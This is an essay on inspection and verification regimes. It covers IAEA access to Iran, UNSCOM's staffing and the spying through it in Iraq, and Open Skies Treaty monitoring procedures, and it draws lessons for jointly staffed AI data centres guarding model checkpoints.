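Bomb damage explains only part of the closure. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, and the Agency confirmed that the June 2025 attacks left 13 of them unaffected. Three are units of the Bushehr nuclear power plant, where inspectors worked on 1–3 June 2026. The Agency had no access to the other ten during the period covered by its June report. In September 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board that, according to the Agency, no current technical or nuclear safety reason prevented inspectors from entering the damaged facilities (UK Government, 2026).

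A second agreement also failed to reopen the sites. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed an interim deal to end the war, and Grossi said it explicitly gave the Agency the job of supervising work on Iran's nuclear material. According to WSOC-TV's *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites*, he was confident that inspections would follow and said their timing was important but not essential. Iran's foreign ministry had said the day before that no inspections of the bombed sites were scheduled.

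The inspections had still not taken place by October, when Grossi told the Security Council that his inspectors had been ready to return for months. According to his account in Shorouk News (2026), Iran had agreed to open a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to inspectors in 2025, but the attacks prevented the visit. Iran has not accepted the Agency's repeated requests since, and the Agency does not know exactly where the plant is.

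In November 2026 Bushehr was still the only facility open to inspectors. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* describes a report in which Grossi proposed that inspectors return gradually. Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). On 18 November Grossi said the Agency could not confirm that Iran's nuclear activities were peaceful.

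### Did the Board treat the refusals as obstruction?

France, Germany, Britain and the United States demanded that Iran immediately reverse its 2023 removals of inspectors in the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement on Iran's De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (2023), but they made any further response depend on what Grossi reported about the effects. In June 2024, the Board also asked Iran to reverse the removals, but it did not find that Iran had obstructed inspection.

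The Board took a harsher step on 12 June 2025, the day before the Israeli attacks, when it found Iran in non-compliance with its agreement. The grounds quoted in the Agency's later report were Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared nuclear material and activities, not its rejection of inspectors.

According to a UK Government statement (2026), the Agency's Statute obliges the Board to report such a finding to the Security Council, but the Board delayed doing so to give Iran more time. It voted to make the report on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after the finding. The vote was 23 to three, with eight abstentions, and Russia, China and Niger voted against (Al-Monitor, 2026). Russia and China can also veto sanctions in the Security Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the vote "an exercise in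 futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

The case leaves open whether the Board would ever punish a state only for rejecting inspectors. Iran's unexplained uranium gave the Board a stronger complaint, which didn't require it to condemn Iran for using a lawful right. A state that answered the Agency's questions but kept removing its best inspectors would be harder to accuse.

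## Whom the person at the station answers to

When Iran removed French and German inspectors in 2023 over their governments' conduct at the Board, it treated them as though they worked for those governments. Their employer was the Agency, which forbids its staff to take instructions from any government. How well such a rule works depends on who pays and directs the person at the station, and on who can dismiss or prosecute them for breaking the rules. In Iraq, the United Nations first borrowed inspectors from governments, then hired its own after reports that American spies had worked among the borrowed ones.

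### Three kinds of employment

A national officer openly serves the home state, as most Open Skies crews do. Their government pays them, commands them and can sack them, while the state they fly over can only withdraw its acceptance and keep them from coming back.

A seconded expert is on loan to an international body, which directs the daily work. The government at home remains the employer and usually keeps paying the salary. The body can end the loan, but experts know that their careers, including any promotion, depend on the government.

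An international civil servant works for the organisation itself. Article VII of the IAEA Statute makes the Director General responsible for appointing staff, under the Board's regulations on pay and dismissal. Staff may not seek or receive instructions from outside the Agency, or disclose industrial secrets and other confidential information they learn at work. Member states promise in return not to try to influence them. A 1959 text of the Agency's staff regulations also requires each employee to swear to act "with the interests of the Agency only in view". Article VII counts guards as staff, and a data centre would do well to copy that, since a guard who lets a portable drive leave the building can do as much harm as an engineer.

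Only a state can try any of these people, because neither the UN nor the IAEA has a criminal court for its staff. Under the UN's 1946 convention on immunities, the Secretary-General can waive the immunity of UN officials and of experts on UN missions, which lets a local court try them.

| | National officer | Seconded expert | International civil servant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Home government | Usually the home government | The organisation |
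| Who gives orders | Home government | The organisation, in daily work | The organisation |
| Who can dismiss | Home government | The organisation can end the loan; the home government can end the job | The organisation |
| Who can prosecute | Home state, or the host if the home state waives immunity | Home state, or the host if the organisation waives immunity | Home state, or the host if the organisation waives immunity |

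### Who can lift an Open Skies crew member's immunity

Article XIII, Section II of the Open Skies Treaty (Government of Canada text) gives a visiting crew much of the protection diplomats have. The observed state cannot arrest or prosecute them during their stay, although they must respect its laws. After they leave, they keep immunity only for what they did in their official work.

The observing state may waive this immunity when it would impede the course of justice, if the waiver doesn't harm the treaty. But a crew can include people from other member states, and only their own governments can waive immunity for them. If a Norwegian had operated the camera on an American flight over Russia, and Russia had accused him of bribing an airfield guard, only Norway, not the United States, could have let a Russian court try him. A waiver must also be express, so Russia could not have taken Norway's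 silence for consent.

Without immunity, a host that disliked what a crew had photographed could arrest the camera operator on an invented charge, and few specialists would volunteer for the next flight. But immunity also lets a real spy go home unpunished if the government that sent him prefers it.

### Iraq's campaign against American inspectors

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that Iraq complied. UNSCOM relied mainly on staff whom governments lent and paid, according to the UN's plan for its successor (United Nations, 2000). The Arms Control Association describes them as arms and intelligence experts. Few people outside governments would have known how to recognise a hidden nerve-gas programme, and the UN did not have to pay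 the experts it borrowed.

On 29 October 1997 Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told the Security Council that Iraq would no longer deal with Americans working for UNSCOM, and he set a deadline for them to leave. He also asked UNSCOM to stop giving "cover" to the U-2, an American reconnaissance aircraft, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*.

Iran could later cite a clause that let it reject inspectors, but the Security Council recognised no such right for Iraq. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who chaired UNSCOM, therefore refused to inspect without the Americans. *Letter dated 4 November 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (Butler, 1997) describes how three teams left their Baghdad base at 8.30 that morning and reached their sites at about nine. Iraqi officials told them they could go ahead if the Americans stayed out. All three chief inspectors refused, and the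 teams were back at base by 9.30. If they had gone in without the Americans, they would have learned something about the sites, but they would have let Iraq choose its inspectors by nationality.

Butler told reporters on 11 November that Iraq's list of "Americans" included British, Canadian and Danish staff, according to the United Nations (1997). On 13 November Iraq ordered the Americans to leave that day by the road to Amman, and Butler withdrew nearly everyone else. Russia negotiated their return, and inspections resumed on 22 November.

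Butler had called the complaint of American domination "distasteful and wrong". But IPS's *U.N. Seeks Diversity for Weapons Monitors in Iraq* (1997) reports that on 21 November he raised the possibility of a wider mix of nationalities. The dispute resumed in January 1998, when a team arrived under Scott Ritter, a former US Marine officer. An Iraqi statement published by the United Nations (1998) listed nine Americans, five Britons, one Russian and one Australian on the team. The catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Letter dated 12 January 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998) records that Iraq stopped the team's work until the five permanent members of the Security Council took part equally.

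Iraq was asking for something like the mixed national teams that the IAEA's Board had considered around 1960, but for its own reason. By early 1999 Russia, France and China were calling for an end to sanctions on Iraq, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Equal numbers would have given nationals of the governments more sympathetic to Baghdad a majority on each team.

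Iraq's ambassador also argued about whom to count, writing that the Baghdad-based UNSCOM staff who helped visiting teams were mostly drivers and equipment operators and did not change a team's true composition (United Nations, 1998). A charter that required a balance of nationalities would have to settle in advance which staff count, because an equipment operator may have better access to secrets than the chief inspector.

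Butler said he was adding three Chinese experts, but Iraq continued to block Ritter's team. In August 1998 Iraq banned inspections, and on 31 October it ended all dealings with UNSCOM. The inspectors left on 16 December, just before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never returned.

### What American intelligence did through UNSCOM

Within weeks of the strikes, American officials confirmed that they had collected intelligence through UNSCOM, in an operation that UNSCOM's leaders had approved. The Washington Post later reported a second operation that its leaders did not know about. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* distinguishes the two operations, which the public debate often treated as one.

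The first began after UNSCOM concluded that the security forces hiding Iraq's weapons were also the ones protecting Saddam Hussein, and that they used the same coded radio frequencies for both jobs. Ritter suggested that inspectors carry commercial scanners to record the traffic, and Butler's predecessor, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, approved the idea in 1996. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States decoded the recordings, according to a Washington Post article of January 1999 reproduced by Klevnas, in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*

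In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and installed automatic equipment that sent the signals to its National Security Agency (NSA). American officials gave Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, whatever they judged relevant to banned weapons and kept the rest. UNSCOM could not check how they divided it. At one point UNSCOM officials grew so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit NSA headquarters and look at the raw material.

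The second operation used UNSCOM's cameras, which monitored more than 300 Iraqi sites. At first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes, but from March 1996 relay stations sent the pictures to Baghdad by radio. Gellman (1999) reported that the American technicians who built and maintained the system were intelligence operatives, and that they had hidden antennas in the relays to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders. Most of the messages had little to do with banned weapons, but they were valuable to American military planners. One official said Washington had wanted its own source because a multinational body might not keep operating as it had.

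If Gellman's sources are right, the operation also shows how little authority UNSCOM had over its borrowed staff. The CIA told Duelfer about the antennas so that headquarters staff would not interfere, but it kept the secret from both chairmen, who were his superiors. UNSCOM's director of operations, James Moore, an American air force colonel, repeatedly clashed with the system's main designer, who told UNSCOM very little about his work. UNSCOM eventually lost Moore because Washington, his other employer, recalled him. Gellman doesn't say that the clashes were the reason.

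American officials never admitted to the second operation. In January 1999 one of them had said that everyone the United States placed in UNSCOM worked for UNSCOM, and reported to Washington only "afterwards". When Gellman asked again before publishing, spokesmen for four parts of the government declined to repeat any categorical denial. A White House spokesman then said that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but he would not discuss whether UNSCOM had been kept in the dark, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

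The story is more likely true than not. Gellman's article drew on documents and gave a good deal of technical detail, and officials who had firmly denied it stopped doing so. But everyone who described the antennas to him did so anonymously, and Ekeus, who did not believe the story, raised a serious objection. He said the relays stood in the open and Iraqi technicians were always taking them apart, so they should have found an extra antenna.

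Even the operation that officials confirmed remains disputed on other points. Press reports said the intercepts had helped the United States choose targets for the December air strikes. Ritter accused Washington of pushing Britain and Israel out in 1998 to gain control of the intelligence, but American officials said the portable scanners had put inspectors' lives at risk. Butler categorically denied that UNSCOM had spied for the United States.

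### Hiring inspectors instead of borrowing them

In January 1999, RFE/RL reported that France wanted a new inspection system that did not depend on officials lent by governments. A panel that the Security Council set up that month, chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim, reached much the same view. Its report, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999), recommended that inspectors be international civil servants, that the UN limit its use of staff supplied free by governments, and that the UN buy its monitoring technology independently.

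In December 1999 Security Council Resolution 1284 replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its chairman was Hans Blix, a Swede who had previously led the IAEA. His organisational plan put most staff on the UN payroll, so the UN Charter forbade them to take instructions from governments. Specialists on a reserve list would train with UNMOVIC first and receive UN contracts when it called them up. Governments could still supply experts free of charge, but only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval.

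The plan also let governments pass intelligence only to the chairman or to a single office, which would share sensitive material only with people the chairman named. UNMOVIC would give no intelligence in return, but it could ask a government to clarify a report or tell the government what sort of information would be useful. Such requests inevitably reveal something about where inspectors plan to look.

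UNMOVIC lost some experience because of the change of employer. By April 2000 about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, and the rest had to compete for the new posts. The Arms Control Association reported fears that the new inspectors would be worse at spotting inconsistencies in Iraq's declarations. But UNMOVIC's recruits came from 44 countries, compared with about 12 before, according to The Independent.

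Iraq kept the new inspectors out until November 2002. They worked there for less than four months and left days before the American-led invasion of March 2003, while Blix was still asking for more months. Iraq did not expel Americans again, but in January 2003 Saddam Hussein accused the inspectors of doing intelligence work. The inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and neither did the much larger American-led search after the invasion.

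UNMOVIC's new contracts therefore did not win over either government, although both had larger reasons for acting as they did. UNMOVIC also spent too few months in Iraq to show whether the contracts kept spies out. At UNSCOM, about three years passed between the work on the relays and the first published report of hidden antennas.

### The ties that a new contract leaves

A government can't stop the pay of inspectors on a UN salary, but it can still put pressure on them through their passports, their relatives at home and the careers they will return to. Specialists on a reserve list are especially vulnerable because they must earn a living elsewhere between missions, in many cases presumably from their own governments. An official who wants a favour can apply this pressure without issuing an instruction, for example by mentioning a brother's job or asking about plans for next year.

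Governments take family ties seriously when judging their own citizens. In 1998 the United States cut Ritter off from the intercepts partly because of questions about his marriage to a Russian. An international employer can also ask about such ties, but it will know less than the inspector's home intelligence service. UN officials also suspected that Iraqi officials assigned to the UN were warning Baghdad of UNSCOM's movements, according to an account archived by the Global Policy Forum.

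Changing the inspectors' employer made it harder for governments to give them orders openly and gave honest inspectors grounds to refuse, but it didn't enable UNMOVIC to detect an inspector who secretly obeyed such orders.

Paired staffing also depends on national loyalty, which the rules on international civil servants try to suppress. An American at the console reassures Washington because he is loyal to the United States and would report a Chinese attempt to copy the model. If he had no loyalty to any government, he would be a better civil servant, but Washington would have less reason to trust his reports. UNSCOM's trouble came from national loyalties that its leaders either didn't know about or couldn't control, whereas at a paired post both governments know about the loyalties from the start. It may therefore be more honest to let the two engineers at the console openly represent their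 states, and to use international staff for guarding, maintenance and any other job done without a counterpart.

### Punishing a person who breaks the rules

Suppose one of the two engineers copies a checkpoint and the other reports it. The centre can bar the culprit from the building at once, and the host country can send him home. Neither step requires proof that would hold up in court or help from his government. These steps stop him from taking a second copy but don't recover the first, and he may be promoted at home if he acted on orders.

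Leaving punishment to the home country can work when a staff member takes a bribe, because his own government will probably be as angry as the others. NATO can leave the discipline of AWACS crews to their home countries because the members are allies. Between rivals, the arrangement fails in the case that matters most, when the home government ordered the misconduct. The Washington Post's accounts of UNSCOM mention only one criminal investigation of an American, the inspector Scott Ritter. The Justice Department was looking into allegations that he had improperly given American secrets to Israel, not that anyone had deceived the UN.

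The host country could try the engineer only if his immunity were waived. If he were an international civil servant, the head of the organisation could waive it without asking his government. Under Open Skies terms, the waiver would have to come from his own government, which ordered the theft. A charter could remove immunity for unauthorised copying, but each member would then worry that the host might arrest its engineer on a false charge to extract concessions.

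Expulsion is therefore the only sanction the centre could count on against an engineer acting on orders. Any heavier penalty would have to fall on his government. According to Gellman, American officials had considered that they might discredit international arms control, but judged discovery so unlikely and the stakes so high that they went ahead. The Security Council imposed no penalty on the United States, which has a veto there. UNSCOM lost its credibility and was later disbanded.

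Article XII of the Open Skies Treaty makes a state pay compensation for damage it causes to other members while carrying out the treaty. That may work for a damaged aircraft. If a checkpoint were stolen, the other members would have to prove that the government was responsible and put a price on a loss that leaves the original intact. They could avoid both problems by agreeing beforehand that a state owes a fixed sum, and loses access to later checkpoints, whenever an unauthorised copy is traced to one of its nationals, regardless of who ordered the copying. Each government would then have a reason to watch its own engineer. But a government that wanted only the checkpoint it had just taken might accept the penalty.

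## Checking the aircraft, watching each station and keeping the record

Expelling an engineer who has copied a checkpoint doesn't recover it, so a paired post has to rely mostly on checking the equipment beforehand and watching the work closely. The Open Skies Treaty sets out procedures for both, often with time limits in hours, from the first notice of a flight to a report that both states sign.

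On every flight, the observing state photographs the observed state's territory. The observed state, or host, worries that the visitors have hidden extra equipment on board, or will fly too low and get sharper pictures than the treaty allows. The visitors worry that the host will steer them away from something or spoil their film. The treaty lets each side send its own people to check for these problems.

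### Certifying the cameras

Members must certify each type of aircraft and its sensors before anyone uses them for observation. Annex D, in the text on Latvia's legislation website, requires the owner to give at least 60 days' notice of a week of examinations. Up to 40 people may take part, no more than four from any one state. They can spend three eight-hour periods inspecting the aircraft on the ground, and the owner must open any panel that hides a sensor or its connections.

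The examiners then watch the sensors work over a calibration target, which for cameras is black and white bars of different widths. The narrowest bar visible in the picture gives the camera's ground resolution, and the treaty allows nothing sharper than 30 centimetres. A camera picks out finer detail from closer up, so the test also fixes the lowest height at which a crew may use it. If a camera can just show 30-centimetre bars from 2,000 metres, it will show bars of about 15 centimetres from 1,000 metres, so its minimum height is about 2,000 metres.

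According to Clear and Block, images at the permitted resolution let an analyst tell one type of aircraft from another but not identify the exact make or model. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that satellite companies sell slightly sharper images, with a resolution of 25 centimetres.

The owner and the examiners write a report together, and no one may use the aircraft for observation until they agree on its contents. Any state that takes part in the examination can therefore block observation flights by a rival's new aircraft, but a state that doesn't take part has no right to reject the conclusions.

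For aircraft of the same type with the same set of sensors, the owner has to submit only one for certification. Certification can't show that the aircraft that later lands abroad is the same inside, so the host may check it again before each flight.

### Three days' notice and a plan for the route

The observing state must give at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival and name every team member, all of whom the host should already have accepted from the personnel list. Within 24 hours, the host must acknowledge the notice and say whether it wants the visitors to use one of the host's aircraft. If it doesn't, the visitors can bring their own.

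The crew may not use the sensors on the way into or out of the host country. Covers over the sensor openings prevent this, because they can be removed only from outside the aircraft. People from both sides check the covers when the aircraft lands and again just before it leaves the country. The host therefore needs no monitors on board for the journey in.

Once at the airfield, the visitors submit a mission plan with the route and heights they want to fly. Under Article VI, in the Government of Canada text, the host has four hours to accept the plan or propose changes, and the two sides have eight hours from the first submission to agree. The planned take-off must be at least 24 hours after the visitors submit the plan.

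The host may ask for changes because of the weather, a problem at an airfield, or a route that breaks the treaty's rules, for example by circling a single point or crossing its own path without the host's agreement. The host may not propose changes to hide a place. Even where it has declared the airspace dangerous, it must clear the way or propose another height, route or time.

If eight hours pass without agreement, the visitors may refuse to fly. The visit then doesn't count against either state's yearly quota of flights, and the visitors must explain their refusal in writing to every other member. An obstructive host can thus delay a flight by arguing, but the other members will learn of it.

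Suppose the visitors land at hour 0, at the airfield they will fly from, and hand over their plan at hour 2. The limits are then as follows.

| Hour | Event | Source of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| −72 | Latest time for the notice | 72 hours before arrival |
| 0 | Aircraft arrives; both sides check the covers | |
| 2 | Visitors submit the mission plan | Chosen for this example |
| 6 | Host must have accepted it or proposed changes | 4 hours after the plan |
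| 10 | Deadline for agreement | 8 hours after the plan |
| 22 | Host's inspection of the aircraft must be over | 4 hours before take-off |
| 26 | Earliest take-off | 24 hours after the plan |
| 96 | Observation flight must be over | 96 hours after arrival |

The inspection and the talks about the route can run at the same time. The inspection may last up to eight hours, so the host's inspectors need to start by hour 14 to use the full time. Clear and Block describe the visitors submitting their plan after the inspection. If a team waited until hour 10 to submit its plan, its earliest take-off would slip to hour 34.

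A take-off at hour 26 leaves 70 hours for the flight. According to Clear and Block, most European countries need only one day of flying, but a mission over Russia or the United States may need several take-offs and two days or more. The visitors can also use the spare time to wait for clouds to clear.

In this example the host knows 98 hours ahead that a flight is coming but learns the route only 24 hours ahead. Spitzer (2019), in *Cooperative transparency*, points out that a day is still long enough to cover sensitive equipment. The flights are better suited to finding things that are hard to move or hide in a day, such as a new building or a large number of vehicles. An engineer could hide a file from a visiting inspector in far less than a day.

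### Searching the visitors' aircraft

Under Annex F, up to ten of the host's inspectors may search the visitors' aircraft for up to eight hours. They must confirm that the sensors match the certified ones and that the aircraft carries nothing the treaty doesn't permit. The treaty bans equipment that intercepts or records electronic signals, except what the aircraft and its agreed sensors need to work. The antennas that American technicians reportedly hid in UNSCOM's relay stations in Iraq were equipment of this kind.

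Such a device could be small and sit behind a panel, so the inspectors are allowed to use X-ray and ultrasonic equipment and a video probe that reaches into narrow spaces. They can go anywhere in the aircraft, as long as they don't damage or alter it. The visitors can send escorts with them but have no right to read the notes the inspectors take away.

The search also worries the visitors, because an inspector could leave something on the aircraft. A forgotten tool might endanger the flight, and a hidden device might record what the crew say. Both sides therefore list every item before the inspectors carry it aboard, and the visitors check afterwards that everything has come off. If the host can't account for an item, the visitors can fly anyway or go home without using up a flight. A photograph in Clear and Block shows Ukrainian officials in April 1997, before a trial flight over the United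 States, examining the tools that American inspectors were about to use on the Ukrainian aircraft.

If the inspectors find something wrong, the visitors get a chance to show that the equipment complies. If the visitors can't, the host may prohibit the flight. If the equipment passes, the two sides prepare an inspection report, which the host signs to accept the aircraft for this flight. After signing, the host would find it awkward to complain about the equipment on board.

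Inspectors who examine a camera on the ground may still be unsure how sharp its pictures will be from the air. The host can ask for a demonstration flight of up to two hours over a calibration target. It must then give the visitors up to 24 more hours if they need them, which would move the limit in the example from hour 96 to hour 120. If the pictures are too sharp, the host can propose that the crew use the camera only from a greater height. It can also forbid a sensor whose sharpness doesn't depend on height, or prohibit the flight.

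### When the host supplies the aircraft

A host that doesn't trust any foreign aircraft can insist that the visitors use one of its own. Soviet negotiators proposed this "taxi option", as diplomats called it, and Clear and Block record that the United States finally accepted it in January 1992. The visitors then can't bring equipment hidden in their own aircraft, but they have to rely on the host's cameras.

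When the host supplies the aircraft, the visitors may send up to five inspectors, half the number the host may use to inspect a visiting aircraft. They examine only the sensors and the equipment connected to them. The host must supply every permitted kind of sensor at the full resolution the treaty allows, unless the two states agree otherwise. When the visitors bring their own aircraft, they may use weaker sensors.

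If the host's sensors don't match the certified ones, the visitors can accept a different set, fly with the sensors available, wait for a repair, or leave without using up a flight. A host might therefore cause a delay by offering a broken camera, but it would gain little more, since the visitors would still have the right to come back.

| | Visitors bring the aircraft | Host supplies the aircraft |
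|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Up to ten, from the host | Up to five, from the visiting state |
| What they examine | The whole aircraft and its sensors | The sensors and connected equipment |
| What they fear | Hidden or overly sharp equipment | Weak or faulty sensors |
| Who rides along | The host's flight monitors | The visitors' flight representatives |
| Their role with the sensors | They watch | They direct, and may operate |

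Flight representatives, whom the observing state puts aboard the host's aircraft, direct the sensor operators. They may also operate the sensors themselves if they notify the host before take-off, in which case the host is not responsible for poor pictures that result from their handling.

On such a flight, one state's pilots fly the aircraft while the other state's team decides how to use the cameras. This is much closer to the American and Chinese engineers sharing one console than the usual arrangement, in which the second state only watches. It works partly because the jobs are easy to separate. The pilots don't need the visitors' help to fly, and the visitors can check the film to see whether they got their pictures.

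### A monitor for each station

When the visitors bring their own aircraft, the host may put two flight monitors and an interpreter aboard, plus one monitor for each sensor control station. For an aircraft with three stations, that makes five monitors and an interpreter. Three of the monitors can each watch one station throughout the flight, leaving the other two free to follow the route or sit with the pilots.

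The visitors can refuse the extra monitors and take only two, plus an interpreter, if their aircraft weighs no more than 35,000 kilograms at take-off and the observation flight covers no more than 1,500 kilometres. The reason is presumably limited room on board, but having fewer monitors makes watching harder. If the aircraft has three stations and the chief monitor spends the flight with the pilots, the other monitor has to watch all three. That falls short of the continuous watch that the American two-person standard requires.

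The treaty makes no such exception for flight representatives. However small the host's aircraft, the visitors may have one representative for each station, plus two more and an interpreter. They need those places because they have to direct the sensors.

States had years to practise these arrangements because the treaty did not enter into force until January 2002. Spitzer counts more than 400 trial flights before then. Clear and Block (1999) put the American share at 34 by autumn 1998. The crews followed the treaty's procedures, but the two states planned each trial together, usually months ahead, down to details such as who paid for the hotel rooms. The trials therefore taught people the routine but did not show how it would work when the host had little warning and something to hide.

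The Americans used linguists as sensor operators. Recruits had to be experienced aircrew who already spoke Russian well, and they then studied the cameras, the aircraft's systems and film processing. Clear and Block say the Americans combined the jobs to save manpower. A linguist who understood the sensors could also notice when a foreign operator's explanation for changing a setting made no sense, whereas an ordinary interpreter might translate it without noticing.

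Staff turned over so often that every couple of years the agency invited experts from the manufacturers to teach newcomers about each sensor, and it filmed the lectures for those who arrived later. Deputy team chiefs were all pilots or navigators, partly because they might have to explain American air traffic instructions to a foreign crew. A government that wants useful watchers at an AI data centre would likewise have to keep training people to do the work themselves, even if their only job is to watch.

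### What monitors may do, and what they may not

Annex G lets monitors prepare by reading the technical literature on the sensors and the aircraft's operating manual. They may stay aboard for the whole flight, including refuelling stops and emergencies. They may walk around the aircraft, enter the flight deck unless safety prevents it, and listen to the radio and the crew's intercom. They may also use maps, charts and notepads to record the aircraft's movements and how the sensors are working.

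The rights to listen and move about matter because a crew could otherwise follow the rules at the station where a monitor sits and break them elsewhere. A monitor who hears the navigator announce a turn on the intercom can check it against the map and see whether the camera operators react.

The host appoints one of its monitors as chief, who must be its own national. This implies the others need not be, so a small state could presumably borrow a camera specialist from another member. The chief may ask the flight crew questions, recommend how to keep to the flight plan, and speak to air traffic controllers on the aircraft's radio. If he thinks the aircraft is leaving its route, he must tell the crew. He may also tell the controllers if he believes the deviation could threaten safety.

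Monitors may not interfere with the flight crew. That ban doesn't mention sensor operators, whom the treaty defines separately, but nothing in Annex G lets a monitor touch the sensors either. A monitor who sees a violation can object and record it, but can't take over the controls or remove the film from the camera.

This restraint protects the visitors as well as the aircraft. If a monitor could stop a camera whenever he claimed to see a fault, he could claim one over a base his government wanted to hide. The visitors would then lose the pictures, even if his claim was later rejected.

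### The pilot decides where to fly, and the host can forbid sensors

Article VI makes the pilot-in-command "the sole authority for the safe conduct of the flight", so no monitor can order him to turn or stop him from descending. Article VIII lets him leave the planned route because of dangerous weather, a technical fault, a medical emergency, or certain instructions from air traffic control. He may also leave it if weather blocks the cameras, as long as the flight stays safe, the controllers give permission where national rules require it, and sensor resolution stays within the treaty's limit. Everyone aboard from both states must be told of any deviation immediately.

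A dishonest crew could invent an engine problem near a factory it wanted to observe. The treaty deals with this by giving the host a say over the sensors during a deviation and leaving the flying to the pilot.

The host may forbid a sensor if the aircraft drops below the minimum height for using it. Spitzer gives 1,830 metres as the operating height of Sweden's low-level camera. If a storm forced a Swedish aircraft down to 1,500 metres, the camera would show details as small as about 25 centimetres, and the host could have it switched off. The host may also forbid all sensors once a deviation takes the aircraft more than 50 kilometres from its planned path. Up to that distance, the cameras can run unless the aircraft is too low.

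The visitors therefore have less to gain from a false emergency, and nobody has to argue with a pilot about whether a real one is serious enough. But a crew that stays high enough can still use a false emergency to collect extra pictures within the 50 kilometres.

Enforcement depends on the visitors' own operators. The covers that blocked the cameras on the way in can be fitted only from outside the aircraft, so nobody can replace them in flight, and the treaty gives the monitors no switch to turn the cameras off. A monitor presumably tells the operator to stop, since the treaty counts people acting for the host as part of the observed state. If the operator keeps filming, the monitor can note the time. The film should confirm it, because every frame is marked with a number and the time of exposure.

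The treaty also lets the pilot end a flight early for a technical fault that affects safety, and lets the observing state do so if a sensor breaks down. In most cases the shortened flight still counts against the quotas. If the fault lay with the host's aircraft or sensors, the observing state can choose not to count the flight, but then it can't keep the pictures. This stops the observing state from photographing its target, blaming a faulty camera, and claiming another flight while keeping the pictures.

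The host's strongest power is to prohibit, before take-off, a flight that would break the treaty. If it does so, it must write its reason into the mission plan at once and explain it to all members within seven days. Its powers during the flight are narrower and faster to use, because an aircraft crossing the country at several hundred kilometres an hour leaves no time for a meeting.

### Film that both sides watch from camera to copy

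The crew may not transmit any pictures during the flight, and the recordings must stay aboard until it ends. When an operator removes a roll of film or a tape from a sensor, people from both states must be present while someone seals it in a container. They do this as soon as they can, because a loose roll in the cabin would be easy to swap.

Clear and Block describe this routine on a trial flight over Scotland in 1996. A British operator changed the film on an Andover, a British transport aircraft, while an American official watched and then initialled a record that he had seen the change. The American represented the visiting side, since Britain had supplied the aircraft for an American observation flight. Article IX requires both sides to be present for the sealing but doesn't mention initials, which are a useful addition because they tie a named person to a particular roll of film. The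 two countries were close allies, so the episode shows that the routine was practical but not that it would have caught cheating.

The film also carries a record of the flight. The state that supplies the aircraft must mark the start of each roll with the flight's reference number, the date and a description of the sensor. It must number the frames in sequence and add the aircraft's height, position and heading at the start of each period of observation and whenever they change significantly. If someone later removed frames showing a missile site, there would be a gap in the numbering.

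Whichever state develops the film, the other may have up to two officials watch the seal being broken and every step that follows. Film processed in the host country must be ready within three days after the aircraft reaches its point of exit. If the visitors take the film home, they have ten days from their departure to process it, and the host can send its officials there to watch.

A laboratory could ruin the pictures while developing them, for example by using weak chemicals. Annex K therefore lets the watching officials bring thermometers, stopwatches and equipment for testing the chemicals. Before the real film goes in, the laboratory must run a test strip with 21 steps of brightness through the machine. If the result doesn't match the specifications the states have exchanged, the laboratory has to wait to develop the film unless both sides agree to go ahead.

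When there is only one negative, the observing state keeps it and the host receives a copy made directly from it. Some aircraft carry duplicate cameras and produce two original negatives. The state that didn't supply the aircraft then chooses one, and the supplier keeps the other. A supplier that tampered with one of the cameras would therefore risk being left with the spoiled film.

Other members can also ask the observing state for copies. The records in Berlin were one-sided, whereas here two governments can hold copies of the same negative. They can still disagree about what a blurred shape is, but neither can easily claim that the other invented the picture.

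### The mission report

The observing state writes a mission report, and both states sign it before the visitors leave. It gives the date and time of the flight, the route and heights, the weather, and when and where each sensor operated. It also gives the approximate amount of data and the results of the checks on the sensor covers. The visitors normally have to leave within 24 hours of the end of the flight, and must send the report to all other members within seven days after that.

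A visiting team that takes its film home has ten days to develop it. Both states may therefore sign the report before anyone has seen a picture, and the other members may read it before the film is ready. By signing, the two states agree only on what the aircraft and its crew did. It would be hard to get quick signatures if they also had to agree on what was on the ground.

The mission report need not list who operated each sensor. The host knows from the original notice who was on the team and what job each person had, but may need the monitors' notes to show who was at a station at a given minute. The American's initials beside the film change in 1996 were better evidence for joint accountability than the mission report. A data-centre log would need that kind of detail for every copy of a checkpoint.

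### How the rules changed for digital cameras

The original procedure relied on film being a physical object. With a film camera, the watching officials have one negative to follow, and copying it requires a laboratory. A digital picture can be copied in seconds, and the original file may show no sign of it.

Members had to face this because film was becoming hard to get. The OSCE's *Report to the 2010 Review Conference* (2010), a speech to a meeting at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, says the Open Skies treaty still relied in 2005 on black-and-white film and camera technology from the 1960s. The treaty's working group on sensors had not functioned for more than seven years. By 2010 Kodak had stopped making two of the three types of film it had produced for Open Skies.

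The revived group included Russian and American specialists who had worked on the treaty for years. In 2008 it invited seven camera manufacturers to explain what they sold, and an American member arranged test flights with digital sensors over a calibration target in Ohio. All the members received the data and used it in workshops to practise reading the pictures and refine their procedures for erasing files. They preferred to test a procedure before making it a rule, which helped when a rule had to work on equipment from several countries.

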